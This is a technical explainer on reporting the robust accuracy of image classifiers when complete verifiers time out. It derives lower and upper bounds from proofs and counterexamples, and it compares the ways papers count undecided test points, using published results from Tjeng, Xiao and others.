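# Reporting robust accuracy when complete verifiers time out

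## Robust accuracy, complete verifiers and the time limit

A neural network can classify an image correctly and then misclassify it after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure this weakness because it is computed only on unaltered test images. Robust accuracy is a stricter measure, defined as the share of test points that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. A program called a verifier can prove whether a test point meets this condition, but some proofs would take impractically long. For many networks, researchers can therefore only give an interval that contains the robust accuracy.

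### When a point counts as robust

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and computes a score f_i(x) for each class i. It predicts the class with the highest score. A test set contains inputs that were not used in training and whose correct labels are known. Papers in this field often use the test sets of MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes. Each test set has 10,000 images.

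The perturbation radius ε is the most that each pixel value may change, up or down. Each value can change independently of the others, so the allowed inputs fill a box around the original image, called an ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value shift by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The altered values must also stay within the valid pixel range.

For a test point x with correct label y, define the margin at an allowed input x′ as

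m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max f_j(x′), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

The point is robust if m(x′) is above zero for every allowed x′. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) use this condition in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and divide the number of robust points by the size of the whole test set. They call the result adversarial accuracy, which is the same quantity as robust accuracy here.

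An image that the network misclassifies when unaltered counts as not robust, because the allowed perturbations include zero. One of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested misclassifies 1.89% of the unaltered images. At ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the images are not robust, including that 1.89%, so the robust accuracy is 95.62%. Dividing the number of robust images by only the number classified correctly when unaltered would give 97.46%. That figure measures how many of the correctly classified images are robust, and it makes the network look better because it excludes the images misclassified from the start.

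Some definitions of robustness ignore the correct label. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network locally robust at a point if it assigns the same label throughout the box. A network can meet this definition and still be wrong everywhere in the box, so counting locally robust points does not give robust accuracy.

Papers use the term "robust accuracy" inconsistently. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it over all possible perturbations, as above, and states that attacks give only an upper bound on it. Yet the results column of its public leaderboard is headed "AutoAttack robust accuracy", where AutoAttack is a bundle of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses "robust accuracy" for the percentage of points where the attack found no adversarial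 example, which is attack accuracy. In a paper about attacks, it is safest to assume that "robust accuracy" means attack accuracy unless the text shows otherwise.

### What an attack can settle

An attack is a search for a counterexample, that is, for an allowed perturbed input that the network misclassifies. The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Each step is

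x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇L(x^(t))) ).

The attack moves each pixel value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the box to its edge. The run stops after a few dozen steps, or sooner if the label flips, and the attacker usually restarts from another random point in the box.

If the attack finds an image in the box that the network mislabels, the network is not robust on that input. Anyone can confirm this by checking that the image lies in the box and running it through the network once. If the attack fails, such an image may still exist, because the search tries only finitely many points in a box with thousands of dimensions, and it chooses them by following the loss uphill from its starting point.

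Mądry and colleagues had evidence for giving a failed attack considerable weight. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also conceded that their exploration could not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, and a single such peak could be a counterexample to robustness.

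Later results justify the concession. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower attack accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of the models. One cause they identified is that when a network's scores are very large, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant can make the attack work again without changing any predictions.

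Tjeng and colleagues could measure exactly how many breakable images PGD missed, because for some networks their verifier gave a definite answer on every test image. For an MNIST network at ε = 0.4, PGD broke 39.22% of the images, while the verifier showed that 48.98% were breakable. The attack accuracy was therefore 60.78% and the robust accuracy 51.02%. A stronger attack would presumably have closed part of that gap, but without the verifier nobody would have known the gap existed. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, PGD broke 4.11% of the images and 4.38% were breakable, so PGD is often close. PGD mostly missed images whose nearest counterexample lay near the edge of the box.

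### Incomplete and complete verifiers

A verifier tries to prove that a point is robust, which an attack cannot do. The point is robust if the correct class has the highest score for every x′ in the box. For a deep network, the set of score lists that the network can produce over the box has a complicated shape, and the two kinds of verifier treat this set differently.

An incomplete verifier replaces the set of score lists the network can produce with a simpler, larger set that contains it, called an outer approximation. If the correct class scores highest throughout the larger set, it also does so throughout the true set, so the proof is sound. If a wrong class scores highest somewhere in the larger set, the verifier can't decide, because those scores may not come from any real input. Incomplete verifiers are fast but fail to certify many robust points.

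A complete verifier works with the exact set. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it either proves a point robust or finds a counterexample.

The difficulty comes from the network's activation functions, above all the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Everything else in a typical verification problem is linear and easy. If the verifier can show that z stays on one side of zero throughout the box, that ReLU is linear there too, and researchers call it stable. For an unstable ReLU, the lower limit l on z is below zero and the upper limit u is above it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual outer approximation, which encloses the graph of the ReLU between straight lines, the upper one running from (l, 0) to (u, u). The area between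 the lines and the true graph is the error, and errors accumulate from layer to layer.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers remove that error by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. A toy network from Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, is small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and one output:

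y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose we want to prove that y is always below 0.6, so the margin is 0.6 − y. The claim is true because y never exceeds 0, but the bounding step does not prove it. If we bound each ReLU separately, the first contributes at most 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1. The straight-line approximation is tighter. For the second ReLU, l = −2 and u = 1, so its value is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. The best resulting bound on y is 2/3, which is still above 0.6.

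Now split on the first ReLU:

- **2x₁ ≤ 0.** The first ReLU returns 0. Since x₁ is at most 0 and x₂ at least 0, the second ReLU returns 0 as well, and y = 0. This case is finished.
- **2x₁ ≥ 0.** The first ReLU returns 2x₁ exactly, with no approximation error. The input to the second now lies between −1 and 1, its upper line becomes (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and y is at most −2x₁ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which is never more than 1/2. This case is finished too.

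One split has proved the claim. If the claim had been y < 0.4, the second case would have needed another split, on the second ReLU. That split would give y = −2x₁ on one side and y = −x₁ − x₂ on the other, and neither can exceed 0. Swisa and Katz instead ask whether y can be −0.5 or lower in the same network. The input (0.3, 0.7) gives y = −0.6, so evaluating the network once on that input answers the question and ends the run.

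The loop is the same on a real network. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If the bound is above zero, the point is robust. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits it into cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and bounds the margin in each. It drops every case with a bound above zero, splits the others again, and stops early if it finds a counterexample. The method is complete, as *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes, because repeated splitting eventually fixes every unstable ReLU. The network is then a single linear function on each remaining piece, and linear programming finds the exact minimum there.

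Each split can double the number of open cases, so n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ of them. With 100 that is about 10³⁰. Stable ReLUs cost nothing here, which is why Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues point the same way. They compared two MNIST networks of identical design, with 4,804 ReLUs each. One had about 121 possibly unstable ReLUs per image and the other about 546, and the second took almost forty times as long on average. (The verifier could also rule out fewer wrong classes in advance for the second network, so instability may not explain all of the difference.)

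The exponential count is a worst case, and good bounds usually prune most of the tree. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, all the others were fixed. But they proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on every instance.

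Splitting on activations makes a verifier complete only when the activation function is piecewise linear, as ReLU is. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, the same splitting tightens the bounds but does not yield a complete verifier. Rounding in computer arithmetic also limits completeness, even for ReLU networks.

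### How a run can end

In theory a complete verifier has two possible answers. In practice a run on one test point can end in six ways.

| Ending | What the user has afterwards | Status of the point |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A guarantee for every allowed input | Robust |
| Counterexample | An input that anyone can check | Not robust |
| Time limit | A partly explored tree of cases | Undecided |
| Memory exhaustion | The same, after the open cases outgrew the machine | Undecided |
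| Error | A crash, or a layer the program cannot handle | Undecided |
| "Unknown" | A program that gave up by itself | Undecided |

A point in the last four rows is undecided only until another method settles it, and an attack may already have done so by finding a counterexample.

Log files often use "sat" and "unsat" in place of the first two endings, and the two words are easy to mix up. The verifier's query describes a counterexample, so "unsat" means none exists and the point is robust.

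The field's annual competition scores all undecided outcomes the same way. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gets nothing for a timeout, a run-time error or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The rules don't list memory exhaustion separately. Grouping these outcomes is harmless for scoring tools, but it hides information that someone needs to decide what to do next, because a longer time limit may resolve a timeout but will not help if the tool doesn't support a layer.

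### Complete in principle, incomplete at the deadline

Every practical evaluation limits how long a verifier may work on one point. Tjeng and colleagues, who stopped their solver at 1,200 seconds per image, noted that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of the queries. However, a user of a complete verifier can raise the limit and settle more points, whereas a purely incomplete method that has computed its bound and failed gains nothing from more time.

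The fraction of images left undecided can be large, and network size predicts it poorly. Tjeng and colleagues left 0.31% of images undecided on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, but 16.45% on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs. On the smaller network, an incomplete verifier designed together with its training method proved robustness for 372 images on which the complete verifier had timed out. With a finite time limit, a complete verifier can therefore miss images that an incomplete one proves robust, so it makes sense to run both.

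Xiao and colleagues gave the same solver an hour per image on the first 100 MNIST test images, for a network with 99.17% ordinary accuracy, and it proved only 19% of them robust. They therefore distinguish "true adversarial accuracy", which is robust accuracy, from "provable adversarial accuracy", which is verified accuracy, the share proved within the time budget. A network can score high on the first and low on the second merely because verification is slow.

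Verifiers have improved a lot since then, and researchers have moved on to harder networks. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, which went on to win, on six networks trained to be verifiable. The runs covered all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The share of runs that timed out ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. It was highest for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, where 1,433 images were left without an answer.

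## Lower and upper bounds from proofs and counterexamples

When a verifier times out on a test point, we don't know whether that point is robust, but the finished runs still bound the robust accuracy within a sandwich interval. The lower bound is the fraction of test points proved robust, and the upper bound is the fraction for which no counterexample was found.

### Deriving the interval

Let N be the number of points tested, V the number that a verifier proved robust, and B the number with a known counterexample, including every image that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. The other Q = N − V − B points are undecided.

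Write R for the number of points that really are robust. All V proved points belong to R, so R is at least V. None of the B broken points does, so R is at most N − B. Dividing by N gives

V/N ≤ R/N ≤ 1 − B/N.

The middle term is the robust accuracy of the tested points. The left end, L = V/N, is the verified accuracy, and the right end is the upper bound, U = 1 − B/N. The width of the interval is

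U − L = (N − B − V)/N = Q/N,

which is the undecided share. The last equality needs B to include every counterexample that anyone has found, by an attack or by the verifier itself. Published upper bounds often leave some of them out.

The derivation also assumes that every verdict is correct. This is usually safe, but *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) found verifiers that reported nonexistent counterexamples and one with a bug that produced false proofs.

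The argument also applies to models that aren't classifiers. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) applied it to a network that reads an image of one to three handwritten digits and writes them out as a sequence. They asked whether a small change to the image could make the output longer than the correct sequence. They gave the solver 30 minutes per image and labelled each image provably robust, vulnerable or unknown. They state that the provably robust images give only a lower bound on the true number of robust images, and that the vulnerable ones give an upper bound. For small radii the solver could prove that no attack would succeed, but as the radius grew it began to time out, and a large share of the images stayed unknown.

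*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same two bounds for classifiers. It calls the verified share, which is the lower bound, "empirical robust accuracy" and then shortens this to "robust accuracy", but attack papers usually use that name for the upper bound.

### Why the verdicts allow nothing narrower

For any whole number k from 0 to Q, exactly k of the undecided points could be robust without contradicting any verdict, because no verdict concerns those points. The number of robust points would then be V + k, so every value from V to N − B, including both ends, fits the evidence. Anyone who reports a narrower interval must be relying on something besides the verdicts.

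Surveys with missing answers have the same problem. If a tenth of the respondents skip a yes-or-no question, the share of all respondents who would say yes could lie anywhere in a range ten percentage points wide. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues provides a direct test of whether undecided points are robust as often as decided ones. Their verifier passes its equations to a separate solver program. With the commercial solver Gurobi, it decided all 10,000 images for the MNIST network whose robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is 95.62%. They then repeated the evaluation with two open-source solvers, and both resulting intervals contain the true value. Cbc gave 95.18% to 95.70%, and the slower GLPK gave 92.70% to 96.50%.

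GLPK left 380 images undecided. Of the 9,620 it decided, 96.36% were robust. Extending that rate to the undecided images would put the robust accuracy at 96.36%, which is 0.74 percentage points too high and even exceeds the 95.89% upper bound that PGD alone had established for this network. The exact answer implies that only 292 of the 380 undecided images, or 77%, were robust, so they were harder than the images GLPK decided.

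### Reading a table of errors

The main results table of Tjeng and colleagues gives bounds on the adversarial error, the share of test images that are not robust, for eleven networks. Subtracting the upper bound on the error from 100% gives the verified accuracy L, and subtracting the lower bound gives U.

The network names combine a training method and a design. "Adv" stands for training on adversarial examples from PGD. "LP_d" and "SDP_d" stand for training against a provable bound on the worst-case loss, which comes from a linear program in one case and a semidefinite program in the other. CNN_A is a small convolutional network and CNN_B a larger one. MLP_A has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, MLP_B has two layers of 200, and RES is a residual network. Converted to accuracy, the table looks like this:

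| Data and radius | Network | Verified accuracy L | Upper bound U | Undecided images | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | LP_d-CNN_B | 97.26% | 97.27% | 1 | 97.38% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | LP_d-CNN_A | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0 | 95.89% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adv-CNN_A | 92.79% | 95.79% | 300 | 95.90% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adv-MLP_B | 90.26% | 90.26% | 0 | 90.97% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SDP_d-MLP_A | 69.19% | 85.64% | 1,645 | 88.49% |
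| MNIST, 0.2 | LP_d-CNN_A | 89.32% | 89.32% | 0 | 90.46% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | LP_d-CNN_B | 75.81% | 75.88% | 7 | 80.30% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | LP_d-CNN_A | 74.21% | 74.21% | 0 | 77.30% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | LP_d-CNN_A | 51.02% | 51.02% | 0 | 60.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | LP_d-CNN_A | 49.80% | 50.16% | 36 | 51.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | LP_d-RES | 22.40% | 22.71% | 31 | 23.48% |

With 10,000 test images, each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points, so the percentages convert directly into counts. For example, the error of Adv-CNN_A lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. The lower bound means that 421 images are certainly not robust, including 96 that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The upper bound means that 721 images lack a proof of robustness, so 300 images have neither a proof nor a counterexample. The remaining 9,279 test images are proved robust, so the robust accuracy is between 92.79%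 and 95.79%.

In five rows, which Tjeng and colleagues mark as having no gap, the lower and upper bounds are equal. Every image in these rows received a proof or a counterexample, so the figure is the exact robust accuracy on the test set. For LP_d-CNN_B at ε = 0.1, only one image received neither.

The equation U − L = Q/N also agrees with numbers that the paper reports separately. For SDP_d-MLP_A, Tjeng and colleagues report that 16.45% of images reached the time limit, which is exactly the width of the interval. They also made three copies of this network that were easier to verify, with many of the smallest weights set to zero. The error bounds for the copies were 14.60% to 25.25%, 15.03% to 18.26% and 17.97% to 18.76%, and the shares of images that timed out were 10.65%, 3.23% and 0.79%, again equal to the widths.

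### Pooling verdicts from several tools

The interval for SDP_d-MLP_A is wider than necessary because it omits 372 extra proofs from an incomplete verifier, which the paper mentions only in a footnote. A sound proof counts no matter which program produced it, so these 372 images can be added to the 6,919 that the complete verifier proved. The total of 7,291 raises L from 69.19% to 72.91% and lowers the upper bound on error from 30.81% to 27.09%. U stays at 85.64% because the footnote adds no counterexamples, and 1,273 images remain undecided. The results table still lists 30.81% because it reports each verifier's own bound.

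The same pooling works for any number of tools. Write V₁, V₂ and so on for the sets of points that each verifier proved robust, and B₁, B₂ and so on for the sets that each attack or verifier broke. Then

L = |V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ …| / N and U = 1 − |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …| / N,

where ∪ joins the sets and the bars count the points in the result, each point once. Another tool can only enlarge these sets. It can't lower L or raise U, however poor it is, so the only cost of running it is computing time.

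All the tools must have examined the same network, on the same test points, with the same allowed perturbations, except that verdicts from one radius can settle points that timed out at another. The box for a smaller radius lies inside the box for a larger one, so a proof at ε = 0.2 also covers the same point at ε = 0.1, and a counterexample found at 0.1 remains a counterexample at 0.2. Verdicts don't carry over between the four LP_d-CNN_A rows for MNIST in the table, because each row is a separately trained network, even though they share a design.

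Pooling also exposes mistakes. If one tool proves a point robust and another reports a counterexample for it, one of them is wrong. Running the network on the claimed counterexample and checking that it lies in the box usually shows which tool is wrong.

AutoAttack pools four attacks in this way, counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of PGD called Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other targeting particular wrong classes with a loss built from differences between scores. The other two are FAB, which looks for a counterexample close to the original image, and Square Attack, which searches without gradients. The variety helps because attacks with different losses and search methods tend to fail on different images.

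### What published totals allow

Pooling results from several tools requires knowing which points each tool settled, but papers usually report only totals. Suppose two attacks each break 20 of 100 images. The pooled upper bound on robust accuracy is 80% if they break the same images and 60% if they break no image in common. Readers who have only the totals can't tell how much the two sets overlap, so they can claim only the 80% bound.

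The union of several sets is at least as large as the largest of them, but their sizes alone do not establish a larger minimum. When only totals are available, the best defensible interval therefore runs from the largest published verified accuracy to the smallest published upper bound.

SDP_d-MLP_A shows how much this can cost. The incomplete verifier proved 65.23% of the images robust and the complete one 69.19%. Those two totals support a lower bound of 69.19%. Only the footnote, which counts the images that one verifier proved and the other did not, gets it to 72.91%. (It also implies that 6,151 images had a proof from both verifiers, and that 768 had one only from the complete verifier.)

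A CIFAR-10 network from Xiao and colleagues shows the same problem at the upper end. It is the "control" network for ε = 8/255, meaning that they trained it without their new method for making ReLUs stable. The verifier had 120 seconds per image. They report three figures:

- PGD accuracy of 31.28%,
- an upper bound of 33.46% from the verifier's own counterexamples,
- verified accuracy of 7.09%.

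PGD broke 6,872 images and the verifier broke 6,654, so PGD gives the tighter upper bound, and robust accuracy is between 7.09% and 31.28%. PGD found counterexamples for at least 218 images on which the verifier found none. The verifier must have timed out on all of these, since a broken image cannot have a valid proof.

The pooled upper bound could be much lower than 31.28%. Both counts of broken images include the 4,931 that the network misclassifies when unaltered. PGD broke another 1,941, and the verifier another 1,723. If PGD broke all of these 1,723 too, the bound stays at 31.28%. If the two additional groups don't overlap, 8,595 images are broken in total and U drops to 14.05%. That extreme is unlikely, since images that are easy for one method to break are often easy for the other. A list of verdicts for each image would have shown where in this range the pooled bound lies, without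 further verification.

Tjeng and colleagues report that, for the networks in their table, their verifier found a counterexample for every image that PGD broke. Pooling PGD's counterexamples with the verifier's therefore leaves U unchanged.

### How a weak attack loosens the upper bound

U is still valid when the attack is weak, but it is higher than necessary because some breakable images are counted as possibly robust. The gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy then includes both undecided images and images that the verifier broke but PGD did not.

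The exact rows for LP_d-CNN_A on MNIST isolate the second kind, because the verifier decided every image. PGD accuracy still exceeds verified accuracy by 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 1.14 at 0.2, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. A reader who saw only the two accuracies at ε = 0.4, 60.78% and 51.02%, could not tell that none of the gap comes from undecided images.

Xiao and colleagues report both upper bounds for most of their networks, which lets the reader separate the two kinds of image even where the verifier did time out. Four of those networks show how much the results vary:

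| Network | PGD accuracy | Verifier's upper bound | Verified accuracy | PGD minus verified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, trained for stable ReLUs | 95.13% | 94.38% | 94.33% | 0.80 points | 0.05% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, control | 91.64% | 83.83% | 77.99% | 13.65 points | 5.84% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, control | 51.58% | 50.23% | 45.53% | 6.05 points | 4.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, control | 31.28% | 33.46% | 7.09% | 24.19 points | 26.37% |

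PGD accuracy and verified accuracy are the most misleading pair for the MNIST control network at ε = 0.3. PGD, with 40 steps, found counterexamples for 836 images, which gives an upper bound of 91.64%. The verifier found counterexamples for 1,617 images, which lowers U to 83.83%. Of the 13.65 percentage points between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy, 7.81 come from images for which the verifier found counterexamples. The other 5.84 points, or 584 images, come from timeouts. In the first row of the table, PGD accuracy is 80 images above verified accuracy, but the verifier timed out on only five.

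For the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, the error goes the other way. The gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy is smaller than the share of images that timed out, because PGD found counterexamples for some of the images that the verifier couldn't settle. The gap can therefore overstate or understate the timeout share. If both accuracies are measured on the same images, however, the gap is an upper bound on the undecided share, because every undecided image lacks both a proof and a PGD counterexample.

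Whether PGD or the verifier gives the lower U seems to depend on how often the verifier finishes. Xiao and colleagues ran their verifier on all 10,000 test images for 17 networks. PGD gave the tighter upper bound for only the two networks with the highest timeout rates, 13.81% and 26.37%. A verifier that completes its search finds a counterexample for every image where PGD would, and for some where PGD would not. If it times out, it may miss a counterexample that PGD finds within a few dozen steps.

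The same paper contains several pairs of upper bounds that the reader should not combine. Xiao and colleagues verified only the first 1,000 test images for the larger networks, and only the first 100 for one very slow network. On that slow network, the verifier's upper bound is 96.00% and PGD accuracy is 95.04%. Taking the smaller of the two would mix results from different samples, because the verifier's bound covers only 100 images.

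### Why PGD misses counterexamples

PGD finds a counterexample only if it starts at a point from which following the gradient leads to one. If such points fill a fraction p of the box, one random start succeeds with probability p, and k independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Twenty starts miss the counterexample about 12% of the time when p = 0.1, and about 98% of the time when p = 0.001. The first restarts therefore lower U quickly, while later ones mostly repeat work on images whose counterexamples are hard to reach.

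Tjeng and colleagues expected p to be small when the nearest counterexample is far from the original image, since fewer of the allowed inputs are then misclassified. They tested this by running PGD once per image from a random start and grouping the images by the distance to their nearest counterexample, which their verifier can compute. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. At the same distance, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained to resist larger perturbations.

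They point out that a developer could therefore train a network so that as many as possible of its counterexamples lie close to the edge of the box. The network would then have high accuracy under PGD even though it is easy to break in principle. A U based on PGD alone would still be a valid upper bound, but it could be far above the network's robust accuracy.

### Attacks in verification papers of 2025 and 2026

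PGD is still common in recent verification work, often as a quick first pass to remove easy cases before the verifier runs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a particularly light version, with ten steps from one random start, followed by branch and bound with a limit of 60 or 300 seconds per query, depending on the benchmark. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses PGD to disprove robustness quickly, and runs α,β-CROWN as the complete verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for one of its main network designs.

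A first pass like this can save a lot of time. *Veriphi* (2026) reports that on 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, attacks broke 40% of the images and the average time per image fell from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The attacks alone put U at no more than 60% for those images. But an attack chosen to save time is only meant to remove the easy cases. It leaves any harder counterexamples to the verifier, and U will not reflect them if the verifier times out or the paper computes U from the first pass alone.

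Some papers run a stronger attack as a separate evaluation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy next to the accuracy that α,β-CROWN certified, and notes that AutoAttack accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy. AutoAttack should leave fewer breakable images in U than a short PGD run. But the gap between the two accuracies equals the undecided share only if the verifier found no counterexample that AutoAttack missed.

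## Counting undecided points and comparing two networks

Many papers report a verification run as a single percentage because an interval is awkward to print in an abstract or rank on a leaderboard. The percentage depends on how they count the undecided points, and this choice can change it by more than the difference between the networks they compare.

### Three figures from one run

Suppose a verifier and an attack examine 1,000 test points. They prove 600 robust, find counterexamples for 250 and leave 150 undecided. Three percentages are then in use:

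| Treatment of the 150 undecided points | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as not robust | 600 / 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Left out | 600 / 850 | 70.6% |
| Counted as robust | 750 / 1,000 | 75.0% |

The 60% and the 75% are the two ends of the sandwich interval, L and U. A figure calculated like the 70.6% always falls between them, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on robust accuracy.

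Verification papers usually count undecided points as not robust. The "provable adversarial accuracy" of Xiao and colleagues works this way, so a timeout lowers it as much as a counterexample does. A public benchmark of certified-robustness methods applies the same rule, with a limit of 60 seconds per image and 100 images from each dataset. It also reports PGD accuracy, an upper bound on robust accuracy, so readers can see how far below it the certified figure lies.

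Papers that count undecided points as robust rarely describe it that way. Attack accuracy counts every point on which the attack failed as robust, including points that no verifier examined. Wang and colleagues met an extreme case when they attacked Show-and-Tell, a model that writes captions for photographs. They tried to make it produce captions longer than 20 words, and PGD succeeded on one image out of 500. Counting the other 499 as robust would give 99.8%. They reasoned that either the model was robust or the attack was too weak, and they developed a verifier to tell the two apart. They ran it on a much smaller model that reads handwritten digits, so the question about Show-and-Tell stayed open. For the small model, they plotted the robust, vulnerable and unknown shares together, which avoids having to choose how to count the unknown points.

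Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) follow the third practice, leaving undecided points out, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They search for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output under every allowed perturbation of a batch of three images. Each query gets 45 seconds of branch and bound. Hadad and colleagues compute the share of robust circuits only over the batches where the verifier returned a verdict, and they report timeout rates of 1% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on a set of German traffic signs, and 5% on TaxiNet, a set of runway images for guiding aircraft on the ground.

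A reader can undo the exclusion of timeouts because the paper gives the rates. For TaxiNet, it reports that 9.5% of the circuits tested from 100 batches were robust. Five timed out, so this is 9 of 95, and the share for all 100 lies between 9% and 14%. For CIFAR-10, the reported 46.5% is 46 of 99, with one timeout, so the share for all 100 lies between 46% and 47%. The experiment compares these circuits, which came from a search that tests only sample inputs, with circuits that the verifier certifies during the search, which are 100% robust. The certified circuits have the higher rate however the timeouts are counted.

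Some results in the paper's appendix, which varies the tolerance, are less secure. The timeout rate for TaxiNet averages 8.6% over five settings. At the strictest tolerance, the reported robust share is 32.1%, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. A standard error depends on the number of cases, and the only count that fits both figures is 26 robust circuits out of 81. The verifier must have timed out on the other 19, so the robust share of all 100 lies between 26% and 45%. The same reconstruction gives 12, 5, 5 and 2 timeouts for the other four tolerances, and the five counts average 8.6, which matches the reported timeout rate.

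### What leaving points out assumes

Let q be the share of the undecided points that really are robust. Nobody knows q, but with V proofs and Q undecided points among N, the robust accuracy is (V + qQ)/N. Write s for the robust share among the decided points, which is the figure that exclusion produces. Then

robust accuracy − s = (Q/N) · (q − s).

The figure is correct only if undecided points are robust exactly as often as decided ones (q = s). In the example with 1,000 points, s is 70.6%. The figure is 10.6 percentage points too high if none of the undecided points are robust, and 4.4 percentage points too low if all of them are.

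The values of q and s probably differ, partly because a misclassified image never needs to time out. Running the network once on the unaltered image settles it. The undecided group therefore contains only correctly classified images, while the decided group includes every misclassified one. The effect is large for Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 control network at ε = 8/255. Their verifier decided 7,363 images and proved 709 of them robust, or 9.6%. But the network misclassified 4,931 of the decided images. Without them, the verifier proved 709 of 2,432 images robust, or 29.2%. There is little reason to expect the undecided images to match the 9.6% rate.

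Among correctly classified images, those that time out are also probably atypical. If the margin stays large throughout the box, even a loose bound proves robustness. If much of the box is misclassified, an attack quickly finds a counterexample. The slow cases are therefore probably those where the smallest margin is near zero, whether positive or negative. This doesn't tell us how many of them are robust, and a reader can't correct for the bias using a simple feature of the image. Xiao and colleagues found that solving time depended mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs and the total number of variables, but some images with few unstable ReLUs still took a long time, and they left the reason as an open question.

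In the solver experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, GLPK's undecided images were robust less often than its decided ones. The same is true of Cbc's, so exclusion overstated the robust accuracy both times:

| Solver | Undecided images | Robust share of the undecided | Robust share of the decided (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 0 | none undecided | 95.62% |
| Cbc | 52 | 85% | 95.68% |
| GLPK | 380 | 77% | 96.36% |

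In the last column, which leaves out undecided points, the weakest solver produced the highest figure. Someone who reported results this way could improve a network's published figure by giving the verifier less time. Counting undecided points as not robust prevents this, because a weaker solver can then lower the figure but not raise it.

This is one easy network, on which nearly every decided image was robust. For a network that is not robust on most images, the error may well go the other way. In the CIFAR-10 case above, s is 9.6%, so excluding the timeouts gives too low a figure if more than about 250 of the 2,637 timed-out images are robust. A reader who sees only a percentage computed without the timeouts can't tell the direction of the error or correct it.

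### Which points belong in the denominator

A separate choice is whether to divide by all test points or only by those that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Robust accuracy uses all of them. The two choices combine, so a single run can produce six different figures. Suppose that 80 of the 250 broken points in the example are ordinary misclassifications, which leaves 920 correctly classified points:

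| Undecided points | Share of all points | Share of correctly classified points |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as not robust | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Left out | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Counted as robust | 75.0% | 81.5% |

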